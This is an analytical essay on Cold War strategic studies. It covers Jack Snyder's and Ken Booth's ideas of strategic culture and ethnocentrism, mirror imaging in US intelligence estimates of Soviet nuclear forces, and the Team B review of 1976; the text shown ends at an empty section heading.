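# Ethnocentrism and strategic culture: Ken Booth, Jack Snyder and Cold War nuclear strategy

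## What was the dispute over Soviet nuclear doctrine about?

Ethnocentrism and strategic culture are concepts in strategic studies, the study of how states prepare, threaten and use force. Ethnocentrism means treating one's own group as the centre and standard, and so interpreting other groups in its terms. Strategic culture means the ideas, emotional responses and habits about strategy that a national community of strategists learns and passes on. The American political scientist Jack Snyder introduced the term "strategic culture" in 1977, in a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. Two years later Ken Booth, who taught strategy in Wales, published *Strategy and Ethnocentrism*, a book about how ethnocentrism distorts military planning.

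Booth and Snyder wrote during a dispute over how seriously to take Soviet statements about nuclear war. Since the 1960s American officials had relied on a particular theory of how nuclear weapons keep the peace, and many supposed that Soviet leaders shared it or would come to. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States, and Soviet officers were still writing about how to win a nuclear war. In *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, Fritz Ermarth (1978) divided the Americans in the dispute into three camps. One held that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, whatever they said. Another held that what they said made no difference. The third took Soviet statements at face value and concluded that the Soviet leadership sought superiority.

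### Deterrence, and what a missile shield does to it

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would hurt the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Against a nuclear power, the threat works only if the victim can still carry it out after being struck first. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, made this the test of American forces. In his San Francisco speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) defined "assured destruction" as the ability to do an attacker unacceptable damage even after absorbing a surprise strike. He said that 400 warheads of about a megaton each would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first.

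Adherents of a war-fighting doctrine worry that deterrence may fail, so they prepare forces to fight a nuclear war, limit damage at home and end the war with an advantage.

Missile defence is the simplest case on which the two ways of thinking conflict. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 warheads, and 400 landing on either would ruin it. If A strikes first and destroys half of B's force, B still has 500 to fire back, which is enough to deter A. Now suppose A builds interceptors that can stop 200 warheads. They are nearly useless against a full attack from B, since 800 warheads get through, but if A strikes first, only 300 of B's remaining 500 get through and A escapes ruin. The interceptors therefore help A much more if it strikes first. B's planners can make the same calculation. They will build more missiles to restore the old margin, and until they have done so they will be somewhat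 tempted, in a crisis, to fire before they lose the chance. Shelters and evacuation plans have the same effect because they raise the number of warheads it takes to ruin A. This is the reasoning behind the American view that missile defence and civil defence are destabilising.

Both schools can read the same numbers correctly and still disagree, because a planner of the war-fighting school is concerned with what happens if deterrence fails, through accident, misjudgment or a war in Europe that gets out of hand. In that case, he would argue, 300 warheads landing would be much better than 500, and a government that could have built the shield but didn't would have failed its citizens. He might add that an enemy who can't count on ruining the country has less reason to try.

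### McNamara's hope

McNamara thought calculations of this kind drove the arms race. In the San Francisco speech, he argued that whatever either side intended, its nuclear programmes would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Action, Reaction*, Arms Control Wonk, 2014). For example, he said Soviet planners would respond to a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system covering the whole United States by adding enough offensive missiles to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He then announced a lighter system, meant to defend against China. He had made the case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at the Glassboro summit that June, and the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

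If one side's buildup provokes the other's, as the theory held, then American restraint might encourage Soviet restraint, and Soviet planners would in time accept mutual vulnerability as American ones had. Kyle Balzer's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*, published in The Strategy Bridge, traces this hope to Western theories of modernisation, which led McNamara to expect that Soviet leaders would rather raise living standards than race. Balzer calls this narcissism, which seems harsh. McNamara conceded in the speech that he could not be certain whether Soviet leaders wanted the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike. He added that the question hardly mattered, because the United States would keep its retaliatory force in any event. His expectation of Soviet restraint, unlike his force planning, depended on a judgement about Soviet intentions.

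The action-reaction view also fitted poorly with how governments buy weapons. Krepon quotes McNamara advising President Kennedy in December 1962 to take any reasonable requirement for strategic forces and double it, which would lead to overbuilding whatever the Soviets did. James Schlesinger, then a strategist at RAND, objected in the late 1960s that budgets and entrenched military services governed what the Soviet Union built, so it responded slowly and sometimes not at all. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary who favoured arms control, ruefully concluded that the Soviets built up whether the Americans did so or slowed down.

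### What Soviet officers wrote

The best-known Soviet text was *Military Strategy*, which a group of officers under Marshal Vasilii Sokolovskii, a former chief of the General Staff, published in 1962. They expected a world war to open with mass nuclear strikes that might decide it. But they also wanted large armies, air and missile defences and protection for the population, in case the war went on. American analysts described official doctrine in similar terms the following March, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). According to them, it called for Soviet forces to attack pre-emptively if general war looked imminent and unavoidable, and to prepare for a conflict that might not be short. This had little in common with McNamara's idea of stability, but the analysts also judged that Soviet leaders believed each side could strongly deter the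 other and expected this to continue for some time.

Secret Soviet military writing is harder to dismiss as propaganda than a published book. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA, supplied restricted issues of the General Staff's journal *Military Thought*. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff recounts what American analysts concluded from this material in 1961. Soviet officers were disputing whether a general war would be a long ground struggle between mass armies or a short one that the first nuclear exchange would mostly decide. Their discussion did not centre on alternative attack strategies and sets of targets, the questions that absorbed American planners.

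Ermarth, who had worked on both countries' strategic policies as an intelligence analyst and at RAND, went through the differences issue by issue. He found that elites in both countries had thought for a generation that an unlimited nuclear war would be a disaster, and he suspected that Russians, given their history, felt this more vividly. But the two sides drew different conclusions. Americans decided that victory and survival had lost their meaning, and they lost interest in air and civil defence. The Soviet leadership debated the question at the beginning and the end of Nikita Khrushchev's rule, with Khrushchev taking both sides, and decided that it had to believe in survival and victory of some kind. Ermarth gave three reasons for this, none of them mad or especially aggressive. Believing otherwise would have meant admitting that a technical invention, in the hands of an enemy whom history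 had supposedly doomed, could derail history. It would also have sapped the army's will to prepare. And a state that faced a powerful and hostile America could hardly announce that it had given up on defending itself.

Americans came to treat deterrence as the only meaningful purpose of strategic forces, and increasingly thought about it separately from the security of particular regions. Soviet planners put preventing war first, but they also wanted forces that would shield an active foreign policy. They never saw deterrence as opposed to the ability to come through a war successfully, and they regarded striving to be able to win as part of deterrence.

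American strategists used "stability" to mean a balance in which neither side has much incentive to strike first or add new forces. The idea was vital to American thinking, but Ermarth found almost no counterpart to it in Soviet strategic writing.

Ermarth qualified the contrast between American and Soviet doctrine, since American doctrine was itself inconsistent. Officials might renounce the ability to destroy Soviet missile silos while engineers pursued the accuracy that would provide it, and war planners might still put silos high on their target lists. In a briefing that autumn at the conference recorded in the International Institute for Strategic Studies' *Prospects of Soviet Power in the 1980s* (1978), Ermarth reviewed the reasons for discounting Soviet talk of victory. It might serve to keep up morale, satisfy ideology or make up for long years of inferiority. Even so, he argued,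 it was evidence of what the people running the Soviet system valued, and so was relevant to their future conduct. That is a fair point, but a wish to win if war comes is poor evidence of how much anyone would risk to start one.

### Mirror imaging and the record of US estimates

Ermarth thought Americans had paid so little attention to these differences because they were culturally self-centred, and that the origins of American strategy had made this worse. The field developed among natural scientists, whose truths are the same in every country, but strategy is more like politics than physics. The resulting error is usually called mirror imaging, which means assuming that another party shares one's own motives and reasoning, and predicting its behaviour from them. Team B, an outside panel led by the historian Richard Pipes, charged in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that mirror imaging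 had led the intelligence agencies to understate Soviet ambitions.

It can just as easily lead in the opposite direction. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question. Garthoff compared two decades of these forecasts with what the Soviet Union later built.

| Forecast made in | What analysts expected | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | 700–800 heavy bombers | never more than 150, plus 50 as tankers |
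| 1954 | 850 refuelling tankers by 1959 | about 70 |
| December 1957 | up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles by mid-1961 | 709 at the peak |
| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 ICBM launchers by mid-1975 | 1,601 |

The bomber forecast began with a trick at a 1955 air display, where Soviet pilots seem to have flown the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers counted at least twenty, which by the usual rules of thumb implied a force of up to forty. Analysts were ready to believe it because, as the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* recounts, they already expected Soviet designers to follow the American sequence of aircraft, from a copy of the B-29 through something like the B-36 to an equivalent of the B-52. Yet the Soviet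 air force had traditionally supported armies in the field and had shown little interest in heavy bombers before the war. Analysts projected American thinking even more plainly when they assumed that the Soviet command must want tanker aircraft to extend its bombers' range to America, since an American commander would have wanted them.

The "missile gap" is a less clear-cut case. Balzer, following the historian Lawrence Freedman, says analysts used American production rates where they lacked evidence. Garthoff puts more weight on the lack of evidence itself, and on a policy of assuming the worst because it seemed prudent. Satellite photographs ended the scare in 1961.

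While the same agencies were crediting the Soviet Union with intercontinental forces it did not have, they were undercounting the forces it was building to strike Europe and Asia. Garthoff regards this as another kind of mirror imaging, one the usual critics had overlooked. Americans saw these theatres as "peripheral", while Soviet generals saw them as the places where NATO's armies and forward nuclear bases stood. As late as 1963 the estimators admitted that they had difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale.

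Forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles then swung from far too high to far too low. NIE 11-8-64, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1964), argued that the Soviet Union did not aim to match American numbers. It reasoned that Soviet leaders knew the United States would detect such an effort and match or outdo it, that money was short, and that some hundreds of ICBMs would be enough to deter. This attributed to Soviet leaders a logic close to McNamara's own. Even the Air Force, which habitually dissented, guessed no higher than 900 launchers for mid-1970. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concedes that analysts missed by about as many launchers in the 1960s as in the 1950s, though the Soviet force was much larger in the 1960s.

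Mirror imaging may not account for the whole of that error. The estimate dates from 8 October 1964, six days before Khrushchev's colleagues removed him. He had held down military spending, and they soon abandoned his restraint, so the analysts may have read Khrushchev correctly. But his fall does not explain why they made the same forecast in 1965 and 1966, while new silos kept appearing. In 1965 they stated their assumption that Soviet leaders wanted a satisfactory deterrent.

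### What hung on the answer

By the mid-1970s three American policies depended on which camp was right. The first was arms control. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had produced the ABM treaty, which restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement that capped ICBM launchers, and negotiations continued. The next agreement could build on a shared idea only if Soviet leaders had signed the ABM treaty because they accepted mutual vulnerability, rather than to head off an American system better than their own. Ermarth thought American negotiators had been too quick to believe that the talks were spelling out norms both sides already accepted.

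Defence spending also raised the question of whether Soviet planners valued stability. The Soviet missile force was now improving in quality as well as size, and Garthoff describes a "second missile gap" alarm, this time over whether American Minuteman missiles could survive an attack in their silos. The United States had no comparable ability to destroy Soviet silos. Ermarth thought this was mainly because officials had decided that having one would be destabilising. That restraint made sense if Soviet planners shared the concern, but otherwise the United States was limiting its forces while the Soviet Union was not.

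The hardest case was limited nuclear operations, which were strikes restricted in number and targets to leave the enemy a reason to show restraint. Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, wanted to give a president options between doing nothing and destroying Soviet society. These would work only if a Soviet commander took a handful of warheads as an invitation to stop, but the doctrine in Sokolovskii's book gave him strong reason to take them as the start of the decisive phase and fire everything he had. However, American analysts with access to Penkovsky's documents had concluded in 1961 that public Soviet warnings about inevitable escalation were not necessarily policy, and that Soviet leaders would try to keep a limited war limited. In his 1977 report for RAND, Snyder examined whether an American president could count on that.

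## Did American intelligence assume that Soviet leaders thought like Americans?

In 1976, the year before Snyder's report came out, the American government let a group of outsiders examine its secret evidence on Soviet forces and argue for a more alarming interpretation. The proposal came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of business executives, retired officers and other public figures who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work. Its members believed the agencies had understated the growth of Soviet strategic forces. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, fended off the idea with the support of all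 the agency heads. His successor, George Bush, agreed to it the following year.

By then outside scrutiny had become harder to refuse, as Pipes (1986) explained in *Team B*, his account of the episode ten years later. The CIA had raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent. Colby had also offered an internal review of the agency's record as a substitute, but it was so damning that, in one board official's view, Bush had to agree to an outside one.

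Three outside panels worked from the same evidence as the government analysts drafting that year's NIE 11-3/8, the annual estimate of Soviet strategic nuclear forces. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and another studied defences against low-flying aircraft. Pipes led the third, on Soviet strategic objectives, which is now known as Team B. Its members included Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary; Daniel Graham, a general who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms-control official.

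Team B acknowledged in its introduction that its members came from among analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) record that they agreed to write a "lawyer's brief". Pipes had asked officials whether they wanted judges or advocates, and they had told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the estimate. The team had twelve weeks, which it admitted was too little for the mass of material. Its members' agreement with one another is therefore weak evidence for their conclusions, though the conclusions could still be right.

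### From satellites to Soviet purposes

Most of what American analysts knew about Soviet forces came from satellite photographs and intercepted signals. These showed where a missile was and roughly how well it worked, but not how the Soviets intended to use it. Human sources might have helped, but the Soviet Union was a closed society, and analysts had to suspect that whatever they heard was disinformation.

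Nobody can assess a weapon without some idea of its purpose. Pipes later gave the example of a man who buys a knife, where it matters whether he is a chef or the leader of a street gang. Team B argued that analysts who avoided the question of Soviet purposes unknowingly assumed that Soviet leaders had the same motives as Americans.

Team B traced those motives to three American traditions. In the commercial tradition, Americans saw peace and the pursuit of profit as normal, believed that both parties to a deal should gain from it, and assumed that people everywhere rationally calculate their own advantage. In the democratic tradition, they saw social equality as natural. The insular tradition came from the country's complete safety from strategic attack until the first Soviet ICBMs. Team B said that analysts brought up on these ideas believed the Soviet Union wanted to protect itself, would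 be content once it could deter an attack, and would then rather spend its money on civilians. They interpreted its military programmes as reactions to American ones and its talk of victory as something like campaign oratory.

Team B's better evidence was the way American analysts sorted Soviet weapons, since it is hard to check whether a national tradition lies behind a sentence about missile numbers. In 1969 the analysts moved medium-range missiles and bombers into a separate section on "peripheral" forces, and explained that American defence planners used basically the same method. Soviet commanders divided their forces differently. The Strategic Rocket Forces, for example, had both medium-range and intercontinental missiles. From 1970 the analysts left the medium-range weapons out of the strategic estimate altogether, so its readers no longer saw a large part of what Soviet planners considered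 strategic.

Team B thought Soviet leaders were committed to world hegemony, believed a country could fight and win a nuclear war, and were building towards superiority for that purpose. Its members denied that a history of invasions had made Russia defensive. They argued that Russia had probably invaded others more often than others had invaded it, and that its rulers sought security at their neighbours' expense. In their view, the regime also lacked legitimacy at home and needed the steady advance of socialism abroad to make up for it.

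An obvious objection to Team B's view was that Soviet leaders had usually backed down when they risked a confrontation with the United States. Team B attributed this to military weakness. Soviet leaders tracked what they called the "correlation of forces", the relative military, economic and political strength of the two sides, and their doctrine was to act boldly once it favoured them. Team B thought the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

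This way of explaining caution made the theory very hard to refute in 1976, because Soviet risk-taking could be read as a sign of aggressive purpose and Soviet caution as waiting. Only the Soviet leaders' conduct after they had gained strength could test the theory. Team B offered two early signs that they were growing bolder, the Soviet threat to intervene in the Middle East war of October 1973 and Soviet support for one side in Angola, but neither comes close to showing that they were willing to risk nuclear war.

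The members disagreed about what Soviet leaders wanted. In the CIA's minutes of a meeting that September, Graham says Soviet leaders were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. John Vogt, a retired air force general, thought they would rather avoid war and wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use nuclear weapons to defend territory. The leaders Vogt described feared nuclear war and counted on Americans fearing it too. The final text accommodated both views. It described Soviet leaders as seeking a superiority that would leave the United States no effective way to retaliate or, failing that, enough of an advantage to use their conventional armies without fear of American escalation.

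### Shelters, submarines and bombers

Civil defence was one of Team B's better examples. From 1966 until 1974, the annual estimates of Soviet defences did not mention it in their summaries, which were normally all that policymakers read. The 1974 summary had one sentence on it, reassuring readers that it could not prevent massive casualties or economic breakdown. In the body of the estimates, analysts wrote that the public was apathetic and that Soviet leaders probably realised civil defence was not feasible. Team B pointed out that many Americans who worked on civil defence held exactly these views about their own programme.

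Meanwhile, evidence of a serious Soviet civil defence effort was growing, some of it in photographs that nobody had examined for that purpose. Builders were putting up shelters in towns and strengthening factories against blast. Emigrants described evacuation drills. The Ministry of Defence had taken direct charge of the programme in 1971, and Team B put its cost at about a billion dollars a year. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the American idea that each side should leave its population exposed.

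But Team B also claimed that the Soviet Union would probably succeed. It cited a 1969 Soviet manual's claim that civil defence could hold losses to 5–8 percent of the urban population, and added that US Strategic Air Command analyses supported this. Team B saw no reason to doubt that casualties would stay at an "acceptable level" if the effort continued. A manual written to encourage civil defence workers is poor evidence of what would happen to Soviet cities. Building shelters also doesn't show that a government expects to win, since it may expect a catastrophe and want fewer people to die.

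Anti-submarine warfare is more revealing, because Team B had to reason about something nobody had seen. American planners counted on missile submarines to survive a Soviet first strike, so it mattered greatly whether the Soviet navy could find them in the open ocean. The 1975 estimate gave it little chance of doing so within ten years. Team B objected that the estimators had described a large and vigorous research programme and admitted to serious gaps in their knowledge of it. Much of the research concerned detecting submarines by means other than sound, such as the wakes they leave on the surface. The objection was reasonable, since the estimators did not know enough to make such a firm forecast ten years ahead.

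Given so much effort, Team B found it difficult to understand why no working system had appeared, and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have "deployed some operational non-acoustic systems". This reasoning is backwards, because failing to find a system is never a reason to think it more likely to exist. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that such a system exists, and an even chance that American intelligence would have spotted it if it did. When nothing turns up, the chance that it exists falls to one in nine. If the system is easier to hide, the chance falls by less. Team B ended the paper more carefully, saying that nobody could yet forecast the odds of Soviet success and that they were not zero.

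Some members had seen the difficulty. At the September meeting they discussed whether Soviet forces might fire missiles on unusually low trajectories, and Vogt asked why the Soviets would not want to. Wolfowitz observed that the Soviets made a practice of concealing important capabilities. Jasper Welch, a serving air force general, replied that they had little to gain by concealing this one. Graham warned against pushing intelligence to prove a negative.

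Team B did some mirror imaging of its own when it assessed the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. Most analysts thought its main use would be against Europe and China. Team B argued that with refuelling in the air it could also reach the United States, and pointed out that the US Strategic Air Command planned to use the FB-111, which had a shorter range, in this way. Team B acknowledged that the Soviet air force had no sizeable tanker fleet, had practised little refuelling and had not sent Backfires to its Arctic bases, but still thought it reasonable to suppose that Soviet designers had intended the aircraft for both missions. The tanker forecast of the 1950s had rested on similar reasoning.

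Team B based part of its argument on a forecast that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984. Together with the Fencer, a smaller strike aircraft, that would be more than Soviet commanders seemed to need for Europe and China. The Soviet Union actually had about 235 Backfires in 1984, up from just over 20 in 1976. It added roughly 30 a year, while the forecast required about 65.

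### Two verdicts on the exercise

In February 1977 the staff who coordinated the intelligence agencies circulated a draft assessment, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). They had reviewed the estimates since 1960 and upheld the charge of mirror imaging. Analysts had assumed that Soviet planners believed in assured destruction and would therefore be satisfied with rough parity. Soviet writings available at the time indicated instead that the leadership had considered that doctrine under Khrushchev and discarded it in the mid-1960s. The reviewers added that if analysts had thought of the Soviet rocket forces as an extension of the artillery, they would have been more likely to expect the Soviets to want superiority.

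The reviewers partly accepted the charge on civil defence. They rejected it on anti-submarine warfare, where analysts had discussed how Soviet methods differed from American ones and had reached a different conclusion. They had hoped Team B would use the same data to build a well-referenced case for its alternative view of Soviet aims, but they found that view "asserted, not documented".

The draft also points to a cause of the problem that has little to do with American traditions. Officials at the State Department and on the National Security Council staff had shown no interest in the agencies' views on Soviet policy, and readers generally kept asking for hard facts. Pipes himself reports that the Nixon White House wanted estimates confined to technical data, and that Henry Kissinger, its national security adviser, disliked estimates he called "talmudic". Analysts may have neglected Soviet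 military writing partly because the people they worked for did not want to read about it.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported a year later, and considered only how the organisers had run the exercise. It approved of bringing in outsiders, and found that the two technical panels had contributed constructively through real give and take with the government's analysts. It concluded that the choice of members for the panel on Soviet objectives had settled the outcome in advance, and that the agencies had made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate eminent opponents. Pipes describes one of these analysts sitting open-mouthed, unable to speak, when a Team B member asked a question.

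The committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Three senators added their own views. One of them, Gary Hart, a Democrat from Colorado, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. He argued that the process already allowed for dissent and that the Defense Department had had more people on the official side than either the CIA or the State Department.

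Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, saw nothing odd in the choice of members. He thought anyone investigating why the estimates had gone wrong would recruit people who had disagreed with them, just as an inquiry into the missile gap in 1962 would have recruited those who had doubted it. He wanted to judge the two sides by how well they had predicted and explained events, and thought the estimates of the previous dozen years had failed that test. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, thought the committee had set itself an impossible task, because nobody can rate the quality of two estimates without deciding which is more accurate.

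Wallop was right about that, but the record showed less than he and Moynihan supposed. The agencies' missile forecasts in the 1960s were too low, which counts against the reasoning behind them but doesn't show that Soviet leaders wanted the extra missiles in order to win a war. Moynihan's test also applies to Team B, whose forecast for Backfire bombers was too high by a factor of about two.

It is still unclear whether Team B changed the 1976 estimate. Pipes maintained that the CIA drastically revised its draft after the two sides met in November. In a letter printed with Pipes's account, Howard Stoertz, the official in charge of the estimate, replied that concern had been growing for several years as evidence of the Soviet buildup accumulated. He granted that some changes responded to valid points from the three panels. The Senate committee also rejected press reports of a complete reversal.

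### Pipes and Garthoff in public

Officials refused to declassify the report, and at a meeting that December Pipes suggested that members might publish articles on the subject without using secret material. His own essay, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", appeared in *Commentary* magazine in July 1977. In it he blamed scientists and arms control enthusiasts for misreading the Soviet threat.

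In his 1986 account, Pipes, like Ermarth, stressed the influence of natural scientists, who had gained a large say in American strategy after 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed that Soviet missiles could reach the United States. These scientists concluded that the only rational use of nuclear weapons was to deter, and that there could no more be a Communist nuclear strategy than a Communist physics. But Soviet officers, writing for one another, held that a pre-emptive nuclear strike could decide a war at the outset, and they ignored mutual assured destruction. The Soviet Union had also kept building after it caught up with the United States in 1969. Asked in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes* (1986) whether Soviet leaders wanted a war, Pipes said they did not, and added that Hitler hadn't wanted one either.

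Stoertz's letter also made a sharper objection, that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on the essay's thesis. Pipes conceded in reply that Soviet military writers now boasted less about winning. He attributed this largely to the publicity around Team B, which had shown Soviet leaders how much such talk harmed them abroad. He noted that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had first called nuclear war unwinnable in January 1977, just after the Team B story broke. Pipes may have been right about the timing, but he was now reading Soviet texts by two different rules. Team B had insisted that Communist rulers cannot tell their own people things they don't mean. On that principle, when the military press changed what it said, he should have considered that Soviet thinking might have changed too. His remaining evidence was the continuing buildup, whose purpose was itself in dispute.

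Garthoff had already argued the opposite in 1978, in the *International Security* article "Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy". He had served on the American delegation to the SALT talks, and like Pipes he drew on Soviet military writing, including *Military Thought*. He concluded that Soviet political and military leaders had come to accept mutual deterrence as a fact. Soviet negotiators had said so when the talks opened in 1969. Officers kept writing about victory because their job was to prepare for a war that the political leadership was trying to prevent.

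Pipes could dismiss the negotiators' statements as meant for Western audiences, but his own case depended on articles that Soviet officers had written for each other, so he could not dismiss those as easily. Garthoff's conclusion is also compatible with much of what Team B reported. Ermarth and Team B both thought that Soviet planners saw the ability to fight as part of deterrence. If so, shelters and accurate missiles do not prove that Soviet leaders believed they could win or that they did not fear American retaliation.

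American policy soon showed that a government can prepare to prevail in a nuclear war and still be deterred. In 1980 President Carter approved a directive that, as Pipes describes it, prepared the United States to wage a protracted nuclear war. Pipes counted this as a vindication. Two years later Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, said that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail deserved to be impeached. Few people in Washington would have taken that as proof that their government thought it could safely start a nuclear war. Inferring Soviet marshals' views from Weinberger's would also be mirror imaging, so the example cannot establish what the marshals believed.

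Team B's report still has admirers. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, reprinted excerpts as *Intelligence Report of Team B*. The editors wrote in a note that some of the same pitfalls still distort American assessments of adversaries. They left out the sentence in which Team B explained how its members came to be on the team.

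## How did Jack Snyder explain Soviet nuclear thinking, and was he right?

Suppose war has broken out in Europe and NATO's armies are losing. The American president orders nuclear strikes on eight airfields in the western Soviet Union, spares the cities, and tells Moscow he will stop if the Soviet advance stops. Whether the order makes sense depends on how Soviet leaders respond. In *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, a report for the US Air Force, Snyder (1977) examined whether Soviet leaders would show the restraint that American plans for limited nuclear operations relied on.

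According to American theory, Soviet leaders would reason roughly as follows. They have lost eight airfields but still have their cities and nearly all their missiles. The small number of warheads suggests the American president wants to keep the war small. If they fire everything, he will destroy their country with the forces he has held back. So they reply with a few strikes of their own, or none, and start to bargain.

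Now suppose these leaders learned their strategy from Soviet officers. They believe the first nuclear strikes may decide a war, and that a country protects itself by destroying the enemy's weapons rather than by trusting the enemy not to use them. They may see the eight explosions as the start of a larger attack or as a sign of hesitation. Every hour they wait, they risk losing missiles and the communications needed to fire them. Their generals recommend a massive strike on American forces, which the president's restraint has only given them time to prepare.

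Snyder claimed only that Soviet leaders might not abide by American notions of restraint, but even modest doubt makes the order to fire hard to justify. If the harm of losing in Europe is rated at 10, a limited exchange that ends the war at 2, and a general nuclear war at 100, firing is the president's better choice only if the chance of Soviet restraint is above about 92 percent. The numbers are invented, but the threshold stays high as long as general war is far worse than the defeat he is trying to avoid.

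### Where Soviet beliefs came from

Snyder thought that historical, institutional and political factors had produced a uniquely Soviet approach to strategy, which he called a strategic culture. Skak, in *Russian Strategic Culture*, traces this kind of study to Nathan Leites, a Russian-born sociologist who had tried to work out the "operational code" of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee.

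The German invasion of June 1941 is the obvious historical influence on Soviet nuclear thinking. Balzer, in The Strategy Bridge, notes that while Americans in the 1950s worried about a nuclear Pearl Harbor, Soviet negotiators worried about another German invasion, this time with nuclear artillery. Institutions mattered too. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, a thesis by a former American defence analyst, points out that Soviet generals wrote about war because it was regarded as their subject in the Soviet system. In the United States, the public discussion was dominated by political scientists and lawyers, who mostly wrote about how to prevent war. The main political influence was Communist ideology, which required officers to maintain that socialism could survive a nuclear war and win it.

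Beliefs formed in this way can outlast the conditions that made them sensible, as the Soviet attachment to pre-emption did. In the 1960s Soviet officers had a practical reason to want to strike first if war looked certain. Andrian Danilevich, a general who advised the General Staff on doctrine, told Hines that crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to fit its warhead. American missiles would have arrived long before they finished. By the mid-1970s crews could launch in about a minute, so they could wait until they had detected an attack and still fire back.

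Andrei Grechko, defence minister from 1967 to 1976, never accepted retaliation as a strategy. He said that it meant waiting to be struck on the head, as in 1941. In 1969 he signed a decision to prepare for retaliation, but then delayed the stronger silos and mobile missiles that the decision called for. Many officers still disliked the idea after he died. Such preferences survive because senior officers train and promote their successors, and because the weapons they choose stay in service for decades.

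The memory of 1941 was only part of the explanation. Soviet estimates of how well the country could retaliate also gave any officer who believed them good reason to dislike waiting. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that the Soviet Union would be able to launch only 2 percent of its missiles after a full-scale American attack. The rocket forces' institute put the figure at 10 percent.

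Snyder gave three caveats. The evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous. Even deeply rooted beliefs might change, though slowly, as technology and other circumstances changed. And in a crisis, the temptations and constraints of the moment might affect Soviet leaders whatever doctrine they preferred. In the case of the eight airfields, a Soviet leader who had believed all his life in massive retaliation would still have to decide whether to give an order that would probably destroy his own country.

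### How far doctrine predicts conduct

To apply Snyder's argument, an American planner had to know how well Soviet military writing predicted what Soviet leaders would do. Benjamin Lambeth (1978), in *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine*, a paper for a Harvard seminar, was more sympathetic to those who took the doctrine seriously than to those who ignored it. He thought it revealed the leadership's general mind-set, including its views on what deterrence required, but he warned against reading it as a "master plan". He also set out the case for ignoring it. On this view, professional soldiers wrote the doctrine but civilians on the Politburo made the decisions, the writings listed what the military wanted in budget fights, and Soviet caution in past crises was a better guide.

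As part of that mind-set, Lambeth found, Soviet writers wanted deterrence to rest on their own strength rather than on the enemy's rationality and goodwill. A president who launches a limited strike of eight warheads and promises to stop is asking Soviet leaders to rely on his rationality and goodwill.

Soviet leaders also had a reason to hide any willingness to fight a limited war, since Americans who expected total retaliation would be less likely to fire the first warhead. Leites suggested in 1982 that they might preach all-or-nothing war in peacetime and turn to "controlled" conduct once war began. Hines found similar concealment on a smaller scale in two textbooks on tactics that a Soviet general edited in 1966. The public one was mostly about nuclear war, while the secret one dealt entirely with conventional fighting under the threat of nuclear attack. Anyone who relied on the published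 doctrine would have underestimated Soviet flexibility.

Snyder and Team B both warned against mirror imaging but drew different conclusions from Soviet doctrine. Team B inferred that Soviet leaders wanted world hegemony, and denied that past invasions had made them defensive. Snyder's argument was about how Soviet leaders might fight, and it holds whether ambition or fear had brought them into the war. If anything, frightened leaders would be more dangerous to a president trying limited strikes, because they would be more likely to mistake an attack with eight warheads for the start of an attack with a thousand.

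Doubts about limited war also did not depend on a theory of culture. A year before Snyder, Strauch (1976) argued in the RAND paper *Information and Perception in Limited Strategic Conflict* that such a conflict would bring surprises and require flexibility, which was not a Soviet strength. He also thought the Soviet Union's collective leadership would probably make steadier and more conservative decisions than the United States, where so much depended on the president.

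### The Soviet witnesses

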